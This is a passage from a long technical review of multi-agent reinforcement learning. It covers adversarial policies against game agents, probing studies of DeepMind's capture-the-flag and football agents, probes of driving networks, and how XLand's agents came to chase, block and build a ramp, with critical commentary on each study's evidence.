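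In the physical games too, agents still lose most of their games to adversaries trained to beat them. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), adversaries won 65% of games in humanoid sumo, 85% in You Shall Not Pass and 91% in Kick and Defend. The paper's rerun of the 2019 method won only 51% in You Shall Not Pass, far below the original 86%, so the rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of training against varied opponents. Most made agents harder to beat than training against a fixed opponent did, but a purpose-trained adversary eventually won more than half its games against agents trained by each method.

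*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simple retraining gave poor protection in games with several agents. PATROL, a more elaborate defence with stronger guarantees, applies only to games between one victim and one adversary whose interests are exactly opposed, and it assumes that the defender knows about the attack in advance.

Self-play can produce equally narrow habits when agents cooperate. In one case from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner that had learned to exploit its weaknesses. The agent relied on both players moving around each other clockwise.

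Blocking has also appeared on real machines. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained racing drones mainly by rewarding them for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of a rival, with no reward for blocking. In one real race, a drone with a slight lead flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. It's hard to tell from one manoeuvre whether the drone was responding to its rival's position or just taking the gate fast. Repeating the approach with the rival on the other side would help settle this.

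These drones coped with several opponents they hadn't trained against, and won 91% of their simulated races on average. But in three real races against a drone that flew poorly, the agent crashed every time, twice when it was clearly ahead. Like the runner, it did worse against an opponent that was bad at the game than against good ones, although nobody had trained this opponent to confuse it.

In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid boxing agent and ran it on two real robots. A network trained on recordings of professional boxers turns each of the agent's decisions into joint movements, which prevents most falls. In simulation, the agent won 76% of bouts against an agent trained by plain self-play and 69% against one trained against a range of past opponents. However, they didn't train an adversary against the finished agent. Most of the agent's test opponents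 also used the same movement network, which limits how strangely they can move. An adversary with direct control of its joints would be a much harder test, since it could learn to do what the blocker on the floor did.

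## Reading game situations from the networks of capture-the-flag and football agents

Gleave and colleagues could tell that an adversary pushed the runner's network into unusual states, but not what those states represented. Probes are better suited to finding that out. The two most thorough probing studies of agents trained in team play come from DeepMind, one on agents that play capture the flag and the other on simulated humanoids that play football.

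### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) announced the version of this work published in the journal *Science*.

In capture the flag, two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it home, but only if their own team's flag is there. Players can tag opponents. A tagged player drops the flag if they are carrying it and is sent back to their own base after a delay. A dropped flag is "stray" until a player touches it. A player from the team that owns the flag returns it to base by touching it, while an opponent who touches it can carry it again.

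The capture-the-flag agents receive only a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels, 15 times a second, rather than a list of objects as in OpenAI's hide-and-seek. The image includes an on-screen display of the flags' status.

Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because they got only one result for 4,500 actions. The researchers added rewards and penalties for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent who carries it, or the other team scoring. They trained 30 agents together, each with its own weights for these events. An agent that did too badly against another copied that agent's network and event weights, with occasional random changes of 20%. The weight for picking up the flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled.

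After 450,000 games, two of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two human players. The agents tagged faster and more accurately than people, but they still won more often than people did after the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level.

### What the probes could read

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later. For each of these 200 features, they used logistic regression to fit a linear probe to the agent's recurrent network, with data from 4.5 million game situations. Logistic regression turns the probe's score l into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−l).

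The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher probability to a random moment when the answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no, so guessing gets 50%. For example, if a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two moments when both flags are stray, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to three moments when they are not, it ranks five of the six possible yes-no pairs correctly, for an AUC of 83%.

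The AUC for reading from an agent's network whether both flags were stray was 91% for the main agent and 70% for one trained by ordinary self-play. The cause of the gap is hard to identify because the self-play agent met only copies of itself, received a fixed number of points for each event and had a simpler memory, any of which could have contributed.

The questions about the future are easier than they sound because they cover only the next 20 frames, which last at most 1.3 seconds. The agent's position and the direction it is running are often enough to answer "Will I be in the opponents' base soon?"

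The agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. This order makes sense, because a player has to find the flag to score but doesn't have to keep track of its teammate. The large early reward for picking up the flag probably contributed too.

### The teammate-flag neuron

Some information became concentrated in single neurons. The researchers tested whether they could answer a yes-or-no question about the game just by checking which side of a threshold one neuron's activation was on. They called a neuron distinctly selective if this gave the right answer in more than 97% of 450,000 steps. The main agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two.

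One of the four neurons was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games, a probe could read this from the network, but the information was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron carried it. Jaderberg and colleagues compare this neuron to concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or thing.

The paper describes the neuron as active if and only if the teammate has the flag, which is slightly stronger than a 97% threshold guarantees. If the teammate carried the flag in 10% of steps, a neuron could meet the threshold while missing up to 30% of those steps.

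They also conclude that such concepts emerged spontaneously through reinforcement learning alone. This is right in the sense that the network was never trained to report who was carrying the flag. But the designers had made "teammate picked up the flag" one of the 13 events with their own reward weights, and the screen displayed the flags' status. The agents were also trained to predict their upcoming rewards. The network therefore received the information, and training strongly favoured retaining it.

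An agent also doesn't necessarily act on a compact signal. A researcher could test this directly by forcing the neuron on while nobody holds the flag and watching whether the agent changes course, which would have been unusually easy with this neuron.

### Following a teammate, then stopping

To find out how the agents played, the researchers cut games into two-second clips and described each step by 56 yes-or-no features, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a Gaussian mixture model grouped the clips into 32 clusters. The researchers didn't specify which behaviours to look for, though the method could only separate behaviours that differed in the 56 features.

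Several clusters matched tactics that human players use. One was "base camping", in which an agent waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. This tactic developed early, and only in agents whose memory worked on two timescales. Defending the home base became more common towards the end of training, as the penalty for an opponent's capture grew. Following a teammate who carried the flag became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

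A decline in escorting doesn't show that the agents lost the concept of escorting a teammate, because how often an agent does something mainly reflects whether it is useful. A footballer who stops taking long shots still knows what a long shot is. The agents may have kept the ability to follow a teammate and found that defending or camping won more games, particularly since their rewards were changing at the same time.

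The teammate-flag neuron makes this more plausible. It had formed by about 200,000 games, and the agents apparently kept it after they had largely stopped following their teammates. Knowing that a teammate has the flag is as useful for waiting in the enemy base for the next flag as it is for escorting the carrier, so the network could keep representing that fact while the agent's response to it changed.

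It is still unclear whether late agents kept the skill of following a teammate. Retraining one with a reward only for its teammate's captures would help to settle this. If it began to escort much sooner than an agent from before the following phase, it had probably kept some of the skill. If not, following was more likely a routine that later training had overwritten.

The study tested the agents on one different task, a version of the game without opponents in which two teammates fetch flags. With no further training, the main agents scored 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents trained on this task and 9 for the self-play agents. Their knowledge of how to find flags and work alongside a teammate carried over. Defending and escorting had no purpose in this version, so the test can't show whether those skills also carried over.

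Clustering also works on the hide-and-seek agents. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) mixed 100 recordings of OpenAI's agents from each of four stages of training and clustered them without access to the agents' networks. The clusters corresponded well to OpenAI's labels for the stages: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence.

The method placed fort building closer to ramp defence than it placed ramp use. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because seekers struggle to find the hiders in both stages. If so, the clusters partly reflect how a game turns out. Each label also applies to a whole stage of training, so any other difference between stages, such as how smoothly the agents ran, could have helped to separate them. The method is good for detecting a change in play without knowing in advance which statistic to track, but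 it can't show whether a hider represents what a ramp is for.

### Football in three stages

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained humanoids with 56 controllable joint movements to play two against two. Learning to run, kick and cooperate all at once would have been very hard, so they divided the training into stages:

1. The players learned to move like people by imitating an hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings.
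2. They practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target.
3. They played full matches in a population of 16, with rewards for goals, for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal. An extra training term kept their play close to what they had learned in the drills.

This last stage took six weeks. The drills were essential. Without them, players in two of the three runs rolled across the pitch instead of running, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. This is strong evidence that the players reused skills from the drills, but the designers chose those skills and arranged for their reuse. No drill involved another player, so the players learned whatever they knew about opponents and teammates from the matches.

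Liu and colleagues then labelled 500,000 moments from matches with about 40 game features and fitted linear probes to the players' recurrent memory. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw observations from five consecutive steps. The table gives balanced accuracies for some of these features.

| Feature | Raw observations | Network's memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is closest to the ball | 65% | 88% | +23 points |
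| Teammate is closest to the ball | 62% | 84% | +22 |
| Opponent is closest to the ball | 62% | 80% | +18 |
| Shooting | 81% | 93% | +12 |
| Opponent is intercepting the ball | 71% | 79% | +8 |
| Pass of 10 metres or more | 78% | 84% | +6 |
| Player is intercepting the ball | 65% | 70% | +5 |
| Player is on the ground | 98% | 99% | +1 |
| Teammate is on the ground | 87% | 79% | −8 |
| Opponent is on the ground | 85% | 68% | −17 |

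The network made it much easier to read who was closest to the ball. Knowing this helps a team because players who aren't closest can move into space instead of chasing the ball. But part of the gain may not come from learning, since even an untrained network might have made distances easier for a linear probe to compare. Liu and colleagues used only the raw observations as a baseline, while Jaderberg and colleagues tested an untrained network but not the raw images. Using both baselines would have made each study more convincing.

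Some information at the bottom of the table was lost between the observations and the memory. For example, whether an opponent had fallen was easy to read from the observations but much harder to read from the memory. A small neural network did hardly better than the linear probe, at 69%, so the information doesn't seem to have been merely stored in a more complicated form. Liu and colleagues suggest that features like these matter less for behaviour. But a fallen opponent is much less able to get in the way than a standing one, so a player that kept track of who could block it would presumably remember which opponents had fallen, unless they got up so quickly that it rarely mattered.

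### Passing and anticipating

The standard version did not directly reward passing. For about the first day of training, both teammates chased the ball. Then they began to divide the work, and by the end only one of them was near the ball in over 85% of the steps the researchers counted. About 6% of touches were passes, and roughly 40% of those travelled more than 10 metres. Players without the ball also moved into better positions to receive it and score, according to a measure that analysts use for human football.

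Adding rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out made the teams worse. The agents evidently learned to cooperate better by trying to win than by being rewarded for behaviour that looks cooperative.

Liu and colleagues measured how much other players mattered to an agent's decisions by moving the ball or one other player to a random place and computing how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, it had less than 5 times as much effect as moving the teammate and about 10 times as much as moving an opponent. Because the test changes one thing at a time, it shows that other players' positions influenced the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent treated an opponent as an obstacle, a rival for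 the ball or something to avoid bumping into.

The researchers also built a probe task, a hand-made game scenario that tests one ability. A player starts deep in its own half with the ball, two defenders stand in the centre, and its teammate waits on the left or right wing. By the end of training, the player scored 60% for kicking towards the teammate's side, where 50% is chance. Trials in which it didn't kick the ball forward, or a defender reached it first, counted as half a success. If half the trials ended that way, the player chose the correct side in 70% of the rest. The player did prefer the correct side, but only weakly for such a simple situation.

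The agents' value estimates also rose when the ball travelled towards the teammate, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4. Liu and colleagues interpret this and the passing score as signs that agents understand the benefit of passing. But the estimates come from the critic, so they are weaker evidence of what the player's own policy network represented when it kicked.

The evidence on anticipation has a similar weakness. Agents whose activations better predicted future game features also won more. Anticipation may have helped them win, but strong players also stay on their feet and keep the ball, which may make their games easier to predict. Testing every network on the same recorded games would remove this advantage.

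### From "who has the flag" to "I am blocking you"

Most of the features in these studies describe the state of the game at a single moment, such as who has the flag or who is closest to the ball. But whether a defender in a corridor is blocking an opponent depends on whether the opponent was about to come through or turn back, and a snapshot may look the same in both cases.

Of the football features, interception is the closest to blocking, since it means taking a ball that was on its way to someone else. For interceptions by the player itself and by its opponents, a probe did only 5 to 8 points better reading the network than reading the observations. For teammates, the results varied too much to interpret. A neural network probe did better than the linear one on the player's own interceptions (77% compared with 70%), so the network may hold some of the information in a form that is harder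 for a linear probe to read. The labels also depend on what happens next, which even a player that understood interception perfectly could not always predict.

Neither study tested a probe for blocking, but a simulator could supply the labels. A researcher would save the game at some moment, remove the defender, and run the game from that point several times. If the flag carrier got home sooner without the defender, the defender had been blocking. The researcher could then test whether a probe on the defender's network predicts blocking better than a probe given only the positions and speeds of all the players.

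Such a probe might help explain a gap in the capture-the-flag agents' defence. On one fixed map, two professional game testers learned to beat the agents consistently after six hours, by mapping the routes the agents preferred and taking others. The agents could not learn between games, so they could not adapt, but an agent that worked out where a flag carrier was heading and cut it off should still have been harder to avoid. On newly generated maps, where they could not prepare, the testers won only 25% of games.

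### When networks keep track of others

Researchers who want an agent to model other agents usually train it to do so. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such agents usually learn to predict opponents' next actions or future states, and finds that predicting the agent's own future rewards sometimes works better. Predicting rewards is closer to blocking, because it concerns how much reward the agent will lose through an opponent's behaviour.

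Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether such knowledge also develops without this training. Their agents played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The agent could decide whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup. Linear probes could predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory, and became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers swapped the partner for one with the opposite strengths, the agent changed the partner's job.

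The probes did much worse on agents that could not assign jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model a partner when they can use the knowledge. This fits the capture-the-flag result, where knowledge of teammates appeared late. However, agents trained with only one partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet the probes predicted partners' speed better from their memories than from those of the agents that could not assign jobs. Some of the information the probes found was therefore probably a by-product of watching the kitchen. The change of job after a swap is better evidence that the agents used what they knew.

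### Predicting other cars

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (June 2026) applied probes to networks that drive simulated cars through recorded traffic scenes. One network had learned by imitating human drivers and another by reinforcement learning. A third predicted the paths of several vehicles at once. The probes had to predict which square of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and the researchers compared them with probes on the raw input.

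All three networks carried more information about other vehicles' future positions than a linear probe could get from the input. With more training data, this advantage shifted towards vehicles that would be close to the car. But the networks did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

Jeon and colleagues add most to the earlier studies by examining when the information appears. The signal for the area right around the car became clearly stronger only in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it. Probe scores averaged over whole games, like those for capture the flag and football, would hide such a failure. However, Jeon and colleagues selected episodes that ended in a crash, where late prediction is most likely. Near misses would make a good comparison, because an earlier signal there would suggest that the signal helps the car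 avoid a crash.

The driving networks also relied partly on other cars to stay on the road. Removing all the other vehicles should have made driving easier, but the networks' cars left the road more often. A network can thus predict where other cars will go and still partly use their presence as a cue for where the road is.

Jeon and colleagues not only read the activations but also changed them. When they shifted the network's prediction for another vehicle, for example so that it predicted the vehicle would cross the car's path, the car's planned route changed in 113 of 181 cases across the three networks. This links a prediction about someone else to the agent's own plan, and neither of the DeepMind studies tested this link. But a probe had read the planned route from a later layer, so we don't yet know how often the car would actually have turned or braked.

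## Chasing, blocking and ramp building across the games of XLand

The capture-the-flag and football agents each learned one game, so there were few chances to see whether they could use a skill for a different purpose. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind instead trained agents on a huge range of games, then tested them on new ones, including hide-and-seek, without further training. The agents chased and blocked other players, and at least once one of them made a ramp.

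### Worlds and goals

XLand is a program that generates simulated 3D worlds and games to play in them. Each world has floors at different heights, some joined by ramps, and contains movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The agents receive a small first-person image and can pick up and carry objects. Each agent also has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting place.

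A game gives each player a goal, which the other players can't see. Goals consist of predicates, statements that are either true or false at any moment. There are 212 of them, all built from four relations: near, on, see and hold. For example, near(purple sphere, opponent) is true when the two are within a metre of each other. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can offer several options joined by "or". At each step the player receives

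r = max over options (min over the option's predicates φ)

where φ is 1 for a true predicate and 0 for a false one. Suppose the goal is to hold a yellow sphere near a black cube, or to see the opponent. A player that holds the sphere far from the cube gets min(1, 0) = 0 for the first option. If it can also see the opponent, the second option gives 1, so the reward is 1.

Hide-and-seek takes one predicate per player:

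- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not(see(opponent, me))

Exactly one player scores at each of the game's 900 steps. If the seeker sees the hider for 300 of them, the seeker gets 300 points and the hider gets 600.

The designers therefore gave the agents the concept of seeing. The goal language distinguishes seeing from being seen, a distinction the agents in *Visual Hide and Seek* had to learn on their own, if they learned it at all. XLand agents also had an extra output, trained on correct labels, that predicted whether the predicates in their current goal were true. Whenever a goal mentioned the opponent's view, those labels included whether the opponent could see the agent. No predicate, however, refers to chasing, blocking or building a ramp.

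The structure of goals was also built into the network. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an outside explanation, points out that the network runs a separate copy of its goal module for each option. The agents therefore didn't have to learn what "or" means, as they would have if the goals had been given in ordinary language.

Stooke and colleagues kept hide-and-seek out of training, but the agents did train on games in which their goal was to see the other player while that player had a different goal. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), also lists a symmetric version among the training games, in which each player tries to see the other without being seen. Hide-and-seek was new to the agents because it paired a pure seeker with a pure hider.

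### Five generations of agents

Most randomly generated games are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the program tested each game before using it for training. The agent and a player that acted at random each tried the game ten times, and the program kept it only if the agent did better than the random player and had not already mastered it. In one comparison, removing this filter lowered the agents' scores on their weaker games by about 65%.

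The researchers trained five generations of agents. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent of the one before, and also played against agents from earlier generations. Agents in the first two generations earned points for making their goal true, then false, then true again, as quickly as possible, which encouraged them to interact with the world. The last three generations trained on the normal reward.

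According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. It earned at least one point out of 900 in every automatically generated test game that a human could have solved.

### Hiders, seekers and a rolling ball

Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of generations 4 and 5 on games they had designed by hand and kept out of training.

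| Game | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hider | Changes direction abruptly, which makes it hard to keep in view | Moves away from the seeker, often up a ramp to the far side of a platform |
| Seeker | Searches, then stands still once it sees the hider | Keeps following and rarely loses sight of the hider |
| King of the hill: be the only player at the top | Pushes rivals away, but sometimes fails to reach the top | Pushes rivals away and reaches the top more reliably |
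| Stop rolling: keep a ball off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it | Lifts the ball and drops it, scoring while it falls | Throws the ball up the slope, then blocks it with its body |

The seeker's goal is only to see the hider, but following works better than standing still because a nearby hider has less chance to get behind something. The agents also sought out other players in games that didn't require it, which Stooke and colleagues interpret as gathering information. Chasing may therefore be a habit that is useful in many games, and it would help a seeker whether or not the network represented hide-and-seek as a contest.

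The generation 5 hider may have been using the platform as a screen, or it may have been getting as far away as it could. Placing the nearest cover on the seeker's side would help distinguish the two explanations, because only a hider that understands cover would then move towards the seeker. DeepMind also reports that agents used objects to block an opponent's view, but doesn't give a success rate.

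Of these experiments, the ball game comes closest to testing whether an agent can use blocking for a new purpose. The goal includes the ball, the floor and holding, but not the agent's position on the slope. With no training on the task, the generation 5 agent often trapped the ball between its body and a wall, then scored for the rest of the game without moving.

However, spheres could also roll in the training worlds, so the agent may have practised intercepting them under other goals. It may also have learned to press against any object its goal mentions. The researchers could have checked this by reversing the goal, which is an input to the agent, so that the ball had to reach the bottom. An agent that took account of where it stood relative to the ball's path would step aside.

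Generation 4 earned points in the same game without blocking anything, so a good score alone wouldn't have revealed the difference. Stooke and colleagues noticed it by watching the agents. They describe what each agent tended to do but don't count how often it did so, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the blocking was.

### A tournament without an arms race

The researchers saved 13 checkpoints, or copies of the agent's network, to track its hide-and-seek skills over time. They saved one every 10 billion steps during the fifth generation. Every checkpoint played every other, and itself, in both roles. This made 169 match-ups, each played once in each of 1,000 different worlds.

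Later checkpoints were generally better at both hiding and seeking, and showed no sign of the forgetting that often affects self-play. The researchers also worked out which checkpoints would form a Nash equilibrium. At first, the best hider kept changing to the newest checkpoint, while the best seeker was still the first checkpoint. Then hiding stopped improving, seeking caught up, and the lead switched several times.

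In OpenAI's game, a similar alternation came from each side adapting to the other. The XLand checkpoints had never trained against each other, and hide-and-seek wasn't among their training games, so the improvements must have come from other games, as Stooke and colleagues suggest. This is good evidence of transfer, although better steering and searching might account for much of it. The result also means that alternating progress isn't enough to identify an autocurriculum.

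The same 13 checkpoints played two games designed to test how they dealt with other players. In one, an agent could use either of two spheres, but its opponent needed a particular one. Later checkpoints more often left that sphere alone, though this didn't raise their score on average. The researchers define the game so that the other sphere is always purple, so a growing preference for purple could produce the same pattern.

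The other game was a version of Chicken, in which each player does best by dominating an opponent that gives way, but both lose out if neither gives way. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself and more often dominated checkpoints from very early in training. Its choices therefore depended on how the other player behaved. Stooke and colleagues offer the simple explanation that cooperation is harder with a partner that plays badly, which wouldn't require the agent to judge its partner's skill.

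### A slab becomes a ramp

In another hand-made world, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor, but there was no ramp. The agent could not have met this situation in training, because the program that built the training worlds always provided a way up.

The agent moved around the raised block and began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed partly resting on the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place. A moment later the pyramid came into view beyond the slab, and the agent's estimate of its future reward rose sharply. It walked up the slab and reached the pyramid.

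The designers had supplied the slab and the gadget that held it still. The agent had also climbed many ramps in training, but those were fixed parts of the world. Making a slope from a loose object was new. It also went further than what OpenAI's seekers did, since they only had to move ready-made ramps.

The timing suggests that the agent did not throw the slab to make a ramp. If it had, we would expect its estimate to start rising earlier, for instance when it picked the slab up. The freezing is harder to attribute to luck, because it came before the sharp rise. But an agent that often freezes objects after throwing them will sometimes freeze a useful one by chance. Knowing how often it froze objects that had landed in useless places would help a lot in judging whether this was luck.

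DeepMind's announcement shows the same agents reaching the pyramid in several ways. DeepMind says such behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently. Both observations make sense if the agent keeps trying until something works. Suppose it throws an object every three seconds, or 40 times in a two-minute game, and each throw has a 5% chance of making a usable ramp. It will then succeed at least once in about 87% of games (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If it understood what slabs were for, it should throw them more often than spheres and need far fewer attempts.

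*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* notes that the training algorithm has no component that directly predicts what the world will do next. This makes planning less likely but doesn't rule it out. Bush and colleagues probed a Sokoban agent that also had no built-in planner, and they could still read its future moves from its activations.

Stooke and colleagues call throwing things around emergent and suggest it may be a general response to not knowing what to do. I think the early training probably contributed a lot to it. The first two generations earned reward for quickly changing whether their goal was true, which favours agents that disturb their surroundings. Later generations began by imitating their predecessors, but only at steps where the goal had not just been met, so they copied how earlier agents behaved while searching for a solution.

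In one puzzle that fits this account, the agent had to put the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. It rearranged the cubes until it found a correct arrangement at around 50 seconds, then stopped. The agent receives no signal when it scores, so it had to recognise success from what it saw.

Trial and error combined with recognition also seems to best explain the ramp. Recognition matters because the agent used a movable slab to climb up as soon as one happened to be in the right place. The XLand agent benefited from an accident within a single game, without any change to its network, whereas OpenAI's seekers needed accidents spread over millions of games.

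### Chasms, several ramps and a follower

The agent never scored on six of the 42 hand-made tasks, including *Tool Use Climb 1*, in which it had to use objects to reach a higher floor. This sounds very similar to the pyramid task, so the agent's ability to make ramps seems to have depended heavily on the details of the world. It also failed when it needed several ramps to climb more than one floor. If each ramp depends on a lucky throw, a task that needs three ramps will be much harder than a task that needs one. With the 5% chance assumed above, 40 throws would produce at least three usable ramps only about a third of the time.

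In two other tasks, a chasm separated the agent from its target. The agent scored when the gap was small but not when it was larger. Typically it fell in and couldn't get out. Training worlds never contained inescapable pits, so the agent hadn't learned to avoid them and treated the chasm like any other drop.

Three of the six failures involved getting another player to go somewhere. In the task *Make Follow*, the other player follows the agent, and the agent scores when that player stands on a particular floor. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent lacks the theory of mind to manipulate its follower. A simpler explanation is that the agent probably had very little practice at influencing where others went. Moving an opponent to a given floor was usually impossible in the generated games, and the training filter dropped games on which the agent did no better than chance.

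### A map of the network's activity

To study what the network represented, the researchers used a Kohonen map, a grid of units that places similar activation patterns close together. They recorded 180,000 game states and trained one map for each of three parts of the network: the recurrent memory, the module that processes the goal, and the module that combines the two. For each recorded state, training finds which of the map's 900 units is closest to the state's activations, then moves that unit towards them and its neighbours by a smaller amount.

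Only then did the researchers add labels. For each unit i they calculated

c_i = states at unit i with the property / all states at unit i

If 200 states belong to a unit and the agent is holding an object in 150 of them, c_i is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the map predicts "holding" for all 200 and is wrong about 50. The researchers counted a property as present if the best threshold gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on states with the property and the accuracy on states without it) of at least 0.8 across the whole map.

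| Property | Result | What the network already had |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the game | Found in the memory and the combined module | No clock among its inputs |
| Holding an object | Found in the memory and the combined module | An input that says whether it is holding something |
| Being in a rewarding state | Found | Training to predict the goal's predicates |
| Needing one change or several to score | Found in the goal module and the combined module | The goal as an input |
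| Number of options in the goal | Found in the goal module only | The goal as an input |
| Predicting every predicate correctly, including those of options it isn't pursuing | Not found | Training to predict the goal's predicates |

Stooke and colleagues stress that the agent recognises rewarding states although it never receives the reward as an input. To do this, it must relate what it sees to its goal. But it was trained on labels to predict whether each predicate holds, and the reward follows from the predicates by simple logic, so much of this ability was learned through direct supervision.

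They take the last result to mean that the agent attends mainly to the option it is pursuing. The test is indirect, because it measures whether the activations reveal that all the network's predictions are correct. A network could represent every predicate fairly well without its activations showing when it had made a mistake.

A Kohonen map also organises itself around the largest differences in activity, without using the labels. It can easily miss a property that has only a small effect on the activations, even if a linear probe would find it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the property. The positive results would be more convincing with an untrained network for comparison.

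None of the properties was blocking, hiding or tool use. After the agent climbed the slab, its map looked much as it had at the end of another successful episode, and the researchers call this a "content" state. We can tell from this pattern that things were going well for the agent, but not whether it represented the slab as a ramp.

Hiding would have been particularly easy to test. The part of the network that predicts predicates takes the memory and a description of one predicate as input. The researchers could have had it predict see(opponent, me) while the agent was playing a game that didn't involve sight. A correct prediction would show that the agent kept track of whether it was being seen even when this didn't affect its score.

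One test changed the agent's goal suddenly, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory was erased at the moment of the change, so pursuing one goal didn't interfere with the next. But remembering where things were should have given the agent that kept its memory an advantage, and apparently it didn't.

### Thirty minutes of further training

Finally, Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on some of the hand-made tasks for 100 million steps each, or about half an hour of computing. No agent can score more than 900 on a task, so they reported results as a share of 900. This upper bound is loose because even a perfect player needs time to reach the first reward.

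| Training | Average share of the upper bound | Points out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 100 million steps | 9% | about 80 |
| XLand training only | 39% | about 350 |
| XLand training plus 100 million steps | 77% | about 690 |

They also report an average improvement of 340% from fine-tuning, far more than you would expect from the rise from 39% to 77%. This is probably because they averaged the percentage improvements of individual tasks, so tasks with very low starting scores had a large effect. For example, an increase from 10 points to 200 is an improvement of 1,900%.

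This transfer is much stronger than what OpenAI found after hide-and-seek. The XLand agent already took goals as an input, so it could keep its whole network, while OpenAI had to replace the final layer for most of its tasks. The XLand agent had also practised switching between millions of tasks.

But the agent trained from scratch was a weak baseline. It had half an hour to learn to see, steer and pick things up, and on most tasks it never scored. The other agent had trained for about 2,000 times as long before the comparison began. Its advantage shows that XLand training is useful in general, but any of the skills it had learned could be responsible. To find out whether blocking contributed, the researchers would need to compare this agent on the rolling ball with one that had just as much training in games where blocking never helps.

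The fine-tuned agent also learned *Make Follow*, which it had previously failed. The other player follows it anyway, so the agent only has to learn to walk to the right floor and wait. Its success therefore doesn't show that it had acquired a theory of mind.

### Learning within a few trials

The next version of XLand tested adaptation more directly. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that change the world when a condition is met. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The program can hide some or all of a rule, so players have to discover it by experiment.

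The new agent, AdA, plays the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. Training therefore rewards it for learning things in early trials that help in later ones. On new tasks, it improved within minutes without any change to its parameters, about as quickly as trained human players. Ordinary recurrent networks couldn't do this, so the team had to use a memory that can look back at specific earlier moments.

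AdA's experimentation is less surprising than that of the 2021 agents, because its designers trained it to experiment and included the previous reward in its input. But repeated trials would be an excellent way to study ramp building. If an agent succeeds in its first trial by throwing objects around and immediately puts the slab in place in its second, it has learned what the slab can do. If it goes back to throwing objects at random, it has probably learned very little from its success.

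Other researchers have since worked on how to choose tasks for open-ended training. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) designs the task and the level together, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) provides a benchmark for open-ended learning with several agents. *Endless Terminals* (2026) automatically generates tasks for language models that use the command line. It discards tasks that a strong model, OpenAI's o3, fails in all 16 attempts, which is about half of the candidates. This removes tasks that are probably broken, whereas XLand's filter kept adjusting the difficulty to the agent. All three models in the experiment improved steadily.

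*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to inspect what agents do and guide their training. Such a model might detect that agents had started to block each other even if no one had defined a statistic for blocking. It would still evaluate the agents by their behaviour, as the researchers did when they watched the XLand agents.

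## Changing a concept inside the network to see whether behaviour follows

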